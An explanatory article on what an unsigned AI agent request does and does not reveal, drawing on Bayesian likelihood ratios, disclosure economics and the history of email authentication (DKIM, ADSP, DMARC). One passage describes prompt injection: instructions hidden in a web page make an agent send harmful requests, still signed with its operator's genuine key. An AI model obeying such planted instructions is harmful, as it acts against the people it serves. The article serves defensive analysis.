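# When unsigned AI agent actions become evidence of something wrong

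## What a missing signature can and cannot tell an observer

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation by operating other software. It opens web pages, fills in forms, sends messages and sometimes spends money. A website often cannot tell whether a request came from an agent, a person or an older automated program, or on whose behalf it was sent. Cryptographic signatures partly solve this problem. An operator can have its agent sign what it sends, which lets the recipient trace the message to the holder of a particular key. Few agents sign their messages yet, so websites receive many unsigned requests and have to decide what, if anything, to infer from the missing signatures.

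Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products. It counts a system as an agent if it can work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into steps, change things outside itself and handle loosely worded instructions. In practice, the index required at least three tool calls (requests to an outside program or service) without human help. Seven of the 30 products advertise form-filling, ordering and booking, so a hotel reservation is a fair example.

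### One booking and what an agent can sign

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a room in Lisbon for two nights at no more than €150 a night. The agent picks a hotel and sends the hotel's website a reservation request. The company that operates the agent has a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign the request, the agent's software typically computes a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes) and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, which it sends with the request. The hotel's server, here the verifier, looks up the public key, recomputes the hash and checks that both fit the signature. Anyone can run this check, but only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes it.

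A valid signature does not show who owns the key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, gives an example: anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Credentials, which are signed statements about an actor, help with this problem. The most familiar kind is the certificate, in which a trusted third party vouches that a given public key belongs to a given owner. For the Lisbon booking, one credential might name the company behind the agent and another might record that the traveller allowed it to spend up to €300. The hotel can rely on each credential only as far as it trusts whoever signed it.

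An attestation is a signed statement about how something was made or is running, for instance that the agent's program came from the company's own build system. A signed tool call is the agent's request to use a tool, signed so that a verifier can trace it to a key holder. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run, sets a stricter standard for signed tool calls, requiring that a verifier can later confirm which model issued the call, which tool it invoked and with what arguments, and that nobody tampered with it.

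An action can carry a signature at one level and none at another. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that established identity systems bind an identity to a running program, a session, an access token or a tool's definition, rather than to each tool-call message. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, notes that an agent's call often passes through several machines, while authentication of an encrypted connection extends only to the first machine that ends that connection. "Unsigned" therefore means unsigned at the point where the verifier checks. For example, a hotel that takes reservations through a booking platform might receive an unsigned request from an agent that had identified itself to the platform.

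### Valid, invalid and unsigned

Suppose first that the signature on the Lisbon request is valid. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the most developed protocol for signing web requests. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to the draft, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the booking.

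A signature vouches only for the parts of a request that it covers, and the protocol allows it to cover little more than the hotel's domain name. Anyone who observes such a request can attach its signature to a different request to the same hotel until the signature expires, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. If the dates and room type are in the body of the request, the signature doesn't cover them unless the agent also signs a digest of the body. A dishonest request can also be signed with an honest operator's key. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, but it would still sign its requests with its genuine key. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents they examined.

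According to NIST, a failed check shows only that this signature does not verify for this data under this key, so an observer cannot infer forgery from it. Forgery can cause a failure, but so can an expired signature or a proxy server that rewrites a signed field in transit. Meunier and Major also distinguish the case where the verifier cannot finish the check, perhaps because the site that publishes the key is offline, and they advise against counting such a request as either verified or invalid. A failed signature still leaves fewer possible explanations than a missing one, because somebody tried to sign or to look as if they had. The hotel can then ask how often honest attempts fail.

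An unsigned request could come from many more kinds of sender than a signed one. It may come from a person using an ordinary browser, an agent whose operator never set up keys, or a fraudster who wants to leave no trace. A badly configured intermediary can also strip a signature that an agent did send. According to the IETF draft, a missing signature is no evidence about the sender. That is nearly right while almost nobody signs, but it will become less accurate as more senders do, at a rate that can be calculated.

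### The likelihood ratio of absence

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is literally false, though it is often a sound warning that such evidence is weak. Philosophers of science test it with the Law of Likelihood. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures by how much. So if finding something would favour one hypothesis, failing to find it must favour the rival at least slightly. For example, a fossil intermediate between two living species is good evidence that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one is evidence against a shared ancestor, but very weak evidence, because few organisms fossilise and the search would probably have failed either way.

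For signatures, the calculation needs three quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of all actions in a group that are harmful, before anyone looks at signatures. Legitimate coverage, g, is the share of legitimate actions that carry a valid signature. Harmful coverage, b, is the same share among harmful actions. Of all actions in the group, a fraction p(1 − b) is then harmful and unsigned, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − g) is legitimate and unsigned. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an unsigned action is harmful:

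odds of harm, given no signature = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − b) / (1 − g)]

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The left-hand bracket holds the odds before anyone checked for a signature. The right-hand bracket is the likelihood ratio of absence, the factor by which a missing signature multiplies those odds. (Strictly, 1 − b and 1 − g also take in actions with invalid signatures. The examples below assume that every signature sent passes the check; where many fail, a verifier should count them separately.)

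If b equals g, the ratio is 1 and a missing signature carries no information, whatever the level of adoption. If harmful actors sign more often than legitimate ones, the ratio falls below 1 and an unsigned action is less suspicious than a signed one. The ratio cannot rise far above 1 while g is small, because its maximum, reached when no harmful action is signed, is 1 / (1 − g). *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes signed receipts, issued by the service that an agent contacts, and reports that no service issues them yet. Both coverages are therefore zero and the ratio is 1, so a missing receipt is no reason for suspicion.

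A valid signature and a missing one can differ greatly in strength as evidence. If 5% of harmless actions and 1% of harmful ones are signed, a valid signature divides the odds of harm by five, while a missing one raises them by about 4%. When a signing system is new and few actions are signed, nearly all of the information comes from the signatures that are present.

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful and 99,000 are legitimate. In the first four rows of the table, 10% of the harmful actions carry a valid signature, so the other 900 are unsigned.

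| Legitimate coverage (g) | Harmful coverage (b) | Unsigned and legitimate | Unsigned and harmful | Likelihood ratio of absence | Share of unsigned actions that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 49,500 | 900 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 10% | 990 | 900 | 90 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 99 | 900 | 900 | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 990 | 100 | 10 | 9% |

Across the first four rows, harmful actors behave the same way, but fewer legitimate actions are unsigned. The harmful share of unsigned actions therefore rises, mostly at the very end. When 90% of legitimate actions are signed, more than 90% of unsigned actions are still legitimate. Harmful actions become the majority of unsigned actions only when g slightly exceeds 99%.

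That crossing point depends on the base rate, which is 1% here. If 10% of actions were harmful, the share would reach one half at 90% coverage; if 0.1% were, coverage would have to reach about 99.91%. Security researchers know this effect from intrusion detection, where Stefan Axelsson described it in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022) revisits the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and finds that people in the field still lack a clear sense of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. If the hotel treats every unsigned action as an alarm, its false alarm rate is 1 − g and its detection rate is 1 − b. In the third row, more than half of its alarms are false, even though it catches 90% of harmful actions and flags only 1% of legitimate ones.

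The last row changes only b. If 90% of harmful actions are signed, only 100 remain among the unsigned, and the harmful share drops from 48% to about 9% with legitimate coverage still at 99%. The result therefore depends heavily on how often harmful actions are assumed to be signed. *The case for authenticating AI agents*, from the bot-protection company DataDome, claims that "malicious bots will always evade identification", which amounts to setting b at zero. There are reasons to doubt that. Key pairs cost almost nothing to make. Meunier and Major concede that an agent can abandon the address where it publishes its keys and set up another, and they built their protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. Signed actions by hijacked agents also raise b, since b covers harmful actions rather than harmful operators. Both coverage rates can also change once verifiers penalise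 missing signatures.

### Which group the action belongs to

Every number in the table describes a group of actions that the verifier chooses, which statisticians call the reference class. An unsigned request to the Lisbon hotel belongs to the classes of all web requests, all agent requests and perhaps requests from one operator's agents. The value of g can be close to zero in one of these classes and close to 100% in another.

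At the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues that signed its requests to websites. If all 30 had sent equal amounts of legitimate traffic, signatures would have covered about 3% of it, and a missing signature could have multiplied the odds of harm by at most 1.03. A missing signature is much stronger evidence when a request arrives under ChatGPT Agent's name, because OpenAI documents that it signs each outbound request. Suppose the hotel receives 100,000 requests in that name, 1% of them from impostors, and that 99.9% of the genuine ones arrive with the signature intact. The impostors can't sign as OpenAI because they lack its private key. The hotel therefore receives 1,000 unsigned requests from impostors and 99 genuine ones, so about 91% of unsigned requests in the agent's name come from impostors, whether or not the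 other 29 products sign theirs.

The 91% is the probability that the sender is not who the request names, and an impostor may not intend harm. If the operator sees an unsigned request leaving its own servers, a fault or a process that has bypassed the signing component is a more likely explanation than impersonation.

The method also depends on something in the request that places it in the narrow class. A request from a fraudster who never mentions ChatGPT Agent falls outside that class. Seven of the 30 products publish stable ranges of network addresses together with a fixed User-Agent string, the label a program sends to identify itself to a website. Six others present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Their unsigned requests look like those of the hotel's human visitors, who do not sign either, so the hotel learns practically nothing from the missing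 signature.

Operators can strengthen the inference by publishing a signing policy, a statement that all messages in their name carry a signature. Without one, the hotel has to extrapolate from past traffic, and an unsigned request might come from a new product that the operator has not yet given keys. To be useful, a policy has to specify which products and kinds of message it covers and from what date, and the operator has to follow it.

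*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reaches a parallel condition for audits. When the alleged violation is an absence, the record that should hold the missing item must be complete for the period in question. In a case constructed for teaching, a firm requires an approved permission for every external email that its agent sends with an attachment, and two such emails have no permission on file. For the first, the log of the server that issues permissions is complete, so any permission would appear there, and the missing entry contradicts the firm's claim that a person approved every such email. For the second, a storage migration destroyed that hour of the log, so a permission may have been issued and then lost, and Zhao's verdict is "undecidable".

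### Evidence and grounds for action

The hotel needs more than a probability of 48% to decide what to do. NIST leaves the response to an invalid signature to each organisation's policy, and the IETF draft leaves the treatment of unsigned requests to the website. A sensible policy weighs the harm from each kind of mistake. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a measure of intrusion detection that adds the cost of running the system to the damage from missed attacks. A hotel would also have to include the losses from wrongly turning guests away.

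Say that a fraudulent booking costs the hotel €200 and that refusing a genuine guest costs €50 in lost profit. A confirmation step, such as a text message to the traveller, stops nine frauds in ten and costs an average of €2 per genuine guest, because a few give up. If p now stands for the probability that this particular unsigned booking is fraudulent, the expected costs are:

- accept: 200p
- ask for confirmation: 2(1 − p) + 20p
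- refuse: 50(1 − p)

Confirming a booking by text message is cheaper than accepting it outright once p exceeds about 1.1%. Refusing it is cheaper than accepting it from 20%, but cheaper than confirming it only above about 71%. In the table, an unsigned booking therefore justifies a text message at both 50% coverage, where p is 1.8%, and 99% coverage, where p is 48%. Refusal becomes the cheapest response at 99.9% coverage. If b is 90%, the hotel should still send the text message at 99% coverage. The thresholds fall as the cost of fraud rises. If each fraud cost €2,000, refusal would be cheaper than confirmation from about 19%. Logging costs a fraction of a cent, so it is worthwhile even with almost no suspicion, and the hotel needs logs to estimate g and b for its own traffic.

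Courts also distinguish between admitting evidence and acting on it. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) proposes that a likelihood ratio of at least 10 should support an initial finding that digital evidence is authentic, while the judge or jury separately decides how much weight to give it. Under the same threshold, the missing signature in the last row of the table would be admitted as evidence, since its ratio is exactly 10. But the action in that row is harmful only about 9% of the time, so a missing signature can be reasonable evidence and still be a poor reason to turn someone away.

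The hotel's calculation also leaves out losses to other people. A refused traveller may lose the room, and an agent's developer who has not yet set up signing may lose the customer, but the hotel counts only its own €50 loss. Where only a few large operators sign, these outside losses fall mostly on the other operators and their users. A site that takes them into account will set a higher threshold for refusal than one that counts only its own losses.

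## When silence starts to count against the silent: theory and experiments

Coverage rates respond to how verifiers treat missing signatures. If hotels start asking unsigned visitors for a confirmation code, an honest operator can spare its users the trouble by signing. Once it does, a larger share of the remaining unsigned requests is harmful, so hotels have more reason to suspect them and the next operator has more reason to sign. Economists have studied this loop since about 1980 in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. Their models show how far disclosure can spread without a law requiring it, and what can stop it.

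### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller may print any true statement on the label, or nothing, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and enforce a warranty. If the label promises at least six apples, a careful buyer infers that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer infers from a blank label that the box is empty.

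Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford, uses students' grades to illustrate what economists call unravelling. Suppose that grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and only students above 3.8 show theirs. The average among the others is 2.9, so observers assume 2.9 for anyone who is silent, and every student between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by disclosing. Once they do, the average of the silent falls to 2.45, and students between 2.45 and 2.9 have a reason to disclose too. Each round halves the remaining range, until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

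In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. The salesman can always disclose everything, so in equilibrium he never does worse than under full disclosure. The buyer's estimates must be right on average, so a salesman with a poor product could do better than under full disclosure only if one with a good product did worse, which the option of full disclosure prevents. The buyer therefore learns everything relevant to the purchase.

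Milgrom mentions another stable outcome, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman never says anything useful. He sets it aside because a real buyer would hardly ignore precise information. The equivalent outcome is harder to dismiss for signatures, because a website has to install software and fetch public keys before it can check one. That is hardly worth the effort while nobody signs, and operators gain little from signing while no website checks. Signing and checking may need outside intervention to get started.

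Costs can also stop it partway. In a variant that Smith traces to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, disclosure costs a fixed amount, and sellers disclose only if the higher price covers it. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs 0.1, the lowest fifth of sellers stay silent and buyers correctly value them at 0.1 on average. If disclosure costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

### When some actors cannot disclose

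Milgrom concedes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In practice, a silent seller may have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. In the model that economists took from his paper, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with sufficiently bad news can then hide among those with no news.

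A simple case shows how much this matters. Let quality run evenly from 0 to 1, and let p now stand for the share of actors who can disclose their quality (it no longer means the base rate). The others can't, however good they are. Let v be the value that observers infer from silence. An actor who is able to disclose does so if its quality exceeds v. Two groups are then silent:

- actors who cannot disclose, who make up 1 − p of the population and have an average quality of 1/2
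- actors who could disclose but have a quality below v, who make up pv of the population and have an average quality of v/2

Observers are right about the silent if v equals the average quality of both groups together:

v = [(1 − p)/2 + pv²/2] / [(1 − p) + pv]

Multiplying out gives pv² + 2(1 − p)v − (1 − p) = 0. If s is the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

v = s / (1 + s)

The silent then make up a share s of all actors.

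| Share able to disclose (p) | Share that does disclose | Value inferred from silence (v) | Share of the silent who could not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 90% | 68% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.09 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 0.03 | 3% |

Without any disclosure, observers would value everyone at 0.5. When half of all actors can disclose, the value of a silent actor falls only to 0.41. It falls to 0.25 when about 89% can disclose, and to 0.125 when about 98% can. As with the likelihood ratio of absence, most of the change comes when the share who can disclose is already high.

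This hurts actors who can't disclose. Their average quality is 0.5 in every row, but observers assume it is 0.41, then 0.24, then 0.09. As p rises, there are fewer of these actors, but observers underestimate their average quality by more. Among agents, this group could include software that people run on their own computers and for which nobody issues credentials.

Observers would misjudge fewer operators if they could tell inability from reluctance. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended Dye's model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* and described one sign of reluctance. When investors learn bad news from another source and a manager then releases information showing that things are less bad than they feared, the manager must have been withholding it. Similarly, an operator that starts signing an hour after a website blocks unsigned requests could probably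 have signed before.

### How well people read silence

These models assume that observers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information chooses whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acts on the disclosure or its absence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were too trusting when they saw nothing. Both sides also stated their beliefs. Senders correctly predicted, on average, how receivers would act, and they withheld more when they expected more leniency.

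This was the result without repeated feedback, so it applies most to receivers, such as many websites, that rarely find out what a sender withheld. A hotel may learn of a fraudulent booking only weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the charge, and it seldom learns that a visitor it turned away was honest.

Leniency also slows adoption. If 99% of actors can disclose, as in one row of the table, but observers credit every silent actor with the population average of 0.5, actors below 0.5 have no reason to disclose. About half of all actors then stay silent instead of a tenth, and their true average quality is about 0.25, half of what observers assume.

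Film studios may profit from this kind of leniency when they release a film without showing it to critics first. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding was associated with 10–30% more domestic box-office revenue and with disappointed audiences. Some cinemagoers apparently didn't take the missing reviews as a bad sign. But studios choose which films to withhold, and Brown and his co-authors accept that this selection may explain part of the difference.

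American streetcar companies of the 1890s provide better evidence that silence can unravel outside the laboratory. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, the main financial newspaper of the time, began a quarterly supplement on almost every streetcar company in the country. No law required the companies to report their earnings. Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020) chose this case in *Learning to Disclose* because it comes close to the theory's assumptions. Investors knew that each company knew its own earnings, the newspaper's subscribers bore the direct costs, and the newspaper worked hard to get its figures right.

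About 75% of the companies disclosed their earnings in the first supplement, and almost all had done so by the eighth, in November 1896. The better companies among the silent tended to disclose first. Bourveau and colleagues measured each company's quality by its ratio of earnings to invested capital in the eighth supplement, and found that the average among companies still silent fell steadily.

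They attribute the delay to companies that had not yet reasoned far enough about what others would do. A company that expects others to disclose at random will disclose only if it is above average. One that expects every above-average company to disclose will do so even if it is somewhat below average, and further rounds of this reasoning lower the threshold again. They estimate that companies reasoned further ahead in later supplements, but accept that other models of learning might fit as well. Streetcar companies were deciding whether to report one figure in one newspaper to investors who wanted it. Agent operators deal with many websites, most of which may not check signatures, so they will probably take longer to learn the same lesson.

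Some of the parties that read signatures and attestations will be AI models. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) compared how much ten models disclosed when a claim came as plain text and when a valid attestation supported it. Seven disclosed more with the attestation, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, more than doubled its disclosure. The other three disclosed less, although the attestation gave them more reason to trust the claim. Since the models responded so differently to a valid attestation, there is little reason to expect models to respond alike when one is missing.

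### Signatures disclose identity, not quality

Apple counts, grades and earnings all measure quality, whereas a signature identifies a key holder, who may or may not be honest. In Grossman's market, a seller with an empty box gains nothing by labelling it truthfully, so bad sellers stay silent. But a fraudster who signs with a new key reveals nothing unfavourable and may look respectable. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect harmful actors to leave their actions unsigned. The seller in these models also knows what is in the box, while an operator may not know that an attacker has hijacked its agent.

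Dye's point about inability applies to signatures with little change. Some honest actors can't sign, so a missing signature is ambiguous. Grossman remarked that buyers would treat a claim without a warranty as if the seller had said nothing. Likewise, a request that names its operator but carries no signature deserves no more trust than an anonymous one.

An operator's identity becomes evidence of its quality when verifiers can link it to a record of past behaviour. Operators with good records then sign because they want websites to recognise them, and the average quality of those who don't sign falls, much as it does among students who hide their grades. But an operator with a bad record can make a new key and sign with that, instead of signing under its old name or staying silent.

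### Cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyse what happens when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, randomly paired players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two players who cheat each other earn nothing. Everyone can look up the history of the name they are facing. In each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

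If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous period, and almost everyone cooperates. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, drop the name and return as a newcomer. This would be profitable every time if established players treated newcomers well. Cooperation can still be sustained if established players sometimes cheat newcomers and newcomers put up with it, because players then have a reason to keep a name with a clean history. Friedman and Resnick describe these newcomers as paying their dues.

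The average payoff per period falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 if a tenth of the players change each period. Newcomers bear this loss when they arrive, even if they have never cheated anyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. In principle, everybody could trust newcomers until someone first cheats and then stop cooperating, but a single mistake would then end cooperation permanently.

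They also give examples from the early internet. On eBay, sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship to established buyers at once, and people trading cards for the game Magic expected the partner without a reputation to send first. In an online group for parents of premature babies, a girl who said she was 15 deceived the roughly 400 members for months. The members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicious atmosphere put off some newcomers.

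An agent with a valid signature from an unfamiliar key is in the newcomer's position. The hotel can check that the key matches and still have good reason to ask for a deposit. An honest new operator therefore gains little from signing at first, and the benefit grows only as websites build up a record of its behaviour. In the apple market, by contrast, an accurate label benefits the seller from the first sale. This delay weakens the loop between adoption and suspicion for operators who have not yet begun signing.

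Charging for each new name would make cheating more expensive, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones, and a fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating keeps the poor out.

They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given setting, such as all the auctions on one site. The applicant disguises a new public key with a random number and sends it to a trusted intermediary, who checks who the applicant is and signs the disguised key. The applicant then removes the disguise, so the intermediary knows that this person has an identifier but not which one. Players can still use ordinary names, but in equilibrium nobody does, because players cheat anyone who uses one, and lacking the special identifier marks a player as untrustworthy.

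This works only if every honest player can get one identifier and no cheat can get several. Friedman and Resnick point out that other people could apply on a cheat's behalf, though they expect most people to be reluctant to lend out their real identity. A company may also have good reasons to run thousands of AI agents, so a limit would have to apply to the person or company responsible for them rather than to each agent.

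## Email: from unsigned as normal to unsigned as rejected

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, dates from the early 1980s and originally had no way to check who had sent a message, so anyone could write any address in the From line. From about 2004, industry groups and standards bodies developed three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to make forgery harder. Senders could choose whether to adopt them, and for years a message without them was normal. A later attempt to define what a missing signature meant failed, and it cut innocent people off from their mailing lists. Google now rejects some of the mail that lacks these checks.

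### One message and three checks

Suppose the Lisbon hotel emails a booking confirmation from its own domain, hotel.example, to the traveller's Gmail address. The message has two sender addresses. The hotel's mail server gives one to Google's server when it connects, like the return address on an envelope. The other is in the From line, which the traveller sees.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the envelope address. The hotel uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. Google's server looks up this list and checks that it includes the connecting server. SPF doesn't use signatures, so "authenticated" mail is not always signed.

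DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) does use a signature. Before sending the confirmation, the hotel's server signs the body and selected header fields. It adds the signature to the header, along with the hotel's domain name and a label for the key it used. Google's server fetches the matching public key from the DNS and checks the signature.

A fraudster can pass both checks and still write the hotel's address in the From line. They register fraud.example, publish an SPF list for it and sign with their own key. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version of DMARC, which closes this gap. Google's server takes the domain from the From line and looks in the DNS for a DMARC record that covers it. If it finds one, it compares the From domain with the domains that passed SPF or DKIM. The message passes if at least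 one matches. Otherwise it fails, and the server checks the record for the hotel's preferred response: no particular action ("none"), suspicious treatment such as the spam folder ("quarantine"), or rejection ("reject"). If the hotel has published no record, DMARC doesn't apply to its mail.

### No signature, no conclusion

With DKIM alone, receivers could infer almost nothing from a missing signature. The technical standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), states that receivers should not "determine message acceptability based solely on a lack of any signature". Doing so would have bounced too much legitimate mail. The standard allows one exception, for a sender who has agreed with the receiver beforehand to sign everything.

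They also told receivers to treat a message with only failed signatures exactly like an unsigned one, so a forger gains nothing by attaching a junk signature. This rule discards some information, but signatures on legitimate mail often failed. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, reports a DKIM failure rate in Gmail's records of 10.65% in November 2013 and 6.14% in April 2015. In about 19% of the 2015 failures, the body no longer matched its hash, as happens when an intermediary edits a message. In another 15%, the sender had used too weak a key.

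Unsigned mail could not build a good reputation. Crocker and colleagues considered it reasonable to give unauthenticated mail no trust, because it has no reliable name to which a receiver could attach a history. Each message from an unsigned sender therefore started with no trust, which is milder than counting the missing signature against the sender.

### The first signing policy and the mailing lists

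A domain that signs all its mail knows something useful that receivers don't. Allman, Fenton and colleagues (2009), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Author Domain Signing Practices (ADSP)*, gave domains a way to publish it. They agreed that a missing signature was "not an a priori indication of forgery" and expected most mail to stay unsigned at first. Under ADSP, a domain could publish one of three signing policies in the DNS:

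- "unknown": the domain might sign some or all of its mail
- "all": the domain signs everything
- "discardable": the domain signs everything and encourages receivers to throw away any message that arrives without a valid signature

Mailing lists broke the scheme. Many lists add a footer or change the subject line before sending one subscriber's message to the others, which invalidates the author's signature. *DKIM and Mailing Lists* (Kucherawy, 2011) describes what happens when the author's domain has a "discardable" policy. Another subscriber's mail server follows the policy and rejects the copy. The list software treats the bounce as a sign that the subscriber's address is dead and removes it from the list, even though neither the author nor the subscriber did anything wrong.

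A post to the DKIM working group, *Lists "BCP" draft available* (2010), reports that this happened on one of the IETF's own lists. The poster suggested that servers silently discard such mail instead of rejecting it, which would have saved the subscription, although the subscriber would still have missed the message.

The domains that published "discardable" may well have signed every message they sent. But legitimate coverage (g) has to be measured at the verifier, and mailing lists had invalidated some of the signatures before the messages arrived there. Kucherawy concluded that strict policies would work only for mail that the sender controls from end to end, and advised organisations to send their staff's personal mail from a separate subdomain. This splits one reference class, in which a missing signature is ambiguous, into two, and a missing signature becomes informative in the class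 without the staff's personal mail.

Few organisations adopted any of this. Crocker (2013), one of the editors of the DKIM standard, asked the IETF to retire ADSP, which he called useless, and pointed to DMARC as the newer and already more popular alternative. The IETF reclassified ADSP as "Historic" in November 2013. *Change the status of ADSP (RFC 5617) to Historic* (IETF, 2013) cites almost no deployment in four years, no evidence of the expected benefits, and evidence of harm, including the forced removals from mailing lists.

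### How DMARC made absence informative, one domain at a time

DMARC is more forgiving than ADSP because a message can pass on either SPF or its signature if the other fails. Receivers also send domain owners regular reports on mail that uses their domain, including messages that failed. An owner can use these reports to find a forgotten newsletter service or a misconfigured office server before asking receivers to reject mail. Herr and Levine require owners to fix such gaps first, and warn that this may take many months. In effect, owners measure g for their own domain before they tell receivers to act on failures.

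How strongly an authentication failure suggests forgery depends on the kind of mail the domain sends. Suppose a university's domain appears on 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 come from impostors, and mailing lists and forwarders break authentication for 3% of the genuine ones. If no impostor passes, 1,000 forged and 2,970 genuine messages fail, so about three failures in four are genuine. With the same number of messages and forgeries, a bank that writes only to its customers might see 0.1% of its genuine mail fail this way, and 91% of its failures would then be forgeries. Herr and Levine make a similar distinction, advising domains whose users might post to mailing lists not to publish "reject", or at least to try "none" and then "quarantine" first, for a month or more each.

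The extreme case is a domain that sends no legitimate mail, such as one used only for a website. Every message in its name is a forgery, so its owner can publish a "reject" policy. The 2026 version of DMARC also lets owners set a policy for subdomains that don't exist, since any mail from those is forged too.

The IETF published this version on 20 May 2026 as RFC 9989, a Proposed Standard, with two companion documents on reporting. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), it is the first version of DMARC on the IETF's Standards Track, and work on it began in earnest in 2019.

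DMARC did not solve the mailing list problem. Under the new standard, receivers must not reject a message solely because its domain publishes "reject". They should weigh other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending patterns, and quarantine the message if they have none. Herr and Levine admit that few receivers take such precautions and that the new advice is unlikely to change this. After large consumer mail services began publishing "reject" policies about ten years ago, list software started working around the problem by replacing the author's address in the From line with the list's own address or an altered version of the author's. ADSP never had users on that scale, which is probably why list operators could ignore it.

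Engineers also tried to repair forwarding with more signatures. Under the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), each forwarder checked a message before changing it and signed a record of the results. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) proposes abandoning the scheme after ten years. Receivers could verify the chain, but they still had to decide whether to believe each forwarder in it, and nobody built a reputation system covering thousands of them. Most receivers that used ARC kept short lists of forwarders they already trusted. An unfamiliar forwarder's signature, like a newcomer's pseudonym, gave them no track record to judge. The IETF is now working on DKIM2, a successor to DKIM that would also sign each message's source and destination.

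### Most messages, but only half of the domains

The share of messages that pass these checks differs greatly from the share of domains that have set them up. Message figures come mainly from Gmail. Google's *Internet-wide efforts to fight email phishing are working* (2013) gives shares of the non-spam mail that Gmail users received. Google updated these figures in February 2016. Durumeric and colleagues measured inbound Gmail messages for April 2015. The last two columns of the table show the highest possible likelihood ratio of absence, 1 / (1 − g), at each level of coverage.

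| Date | Valid DKIM signature | SPF | Either | Highest possible ratio, no DKIM | Highest possible ratio, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 76.9% | 89.1% | 91.4% | 4.3 | 12 |
| April 2015 | 83% | 92% | 94% | 5.9 | 17 |
| February 2016 | 86.8% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 7.6 | 38 |

So a missing signature was much weaker evidence than a complete lack of authentication. In 2016, about 13% of non-spam mail still had no DKIM signature, five times the share with no authentication at all. These figures may be somewhat too low. If Gmail's spam filter counted missing authentication against a message, some legitimate unauthenticated mail went to the spam folder and wasn't counted.

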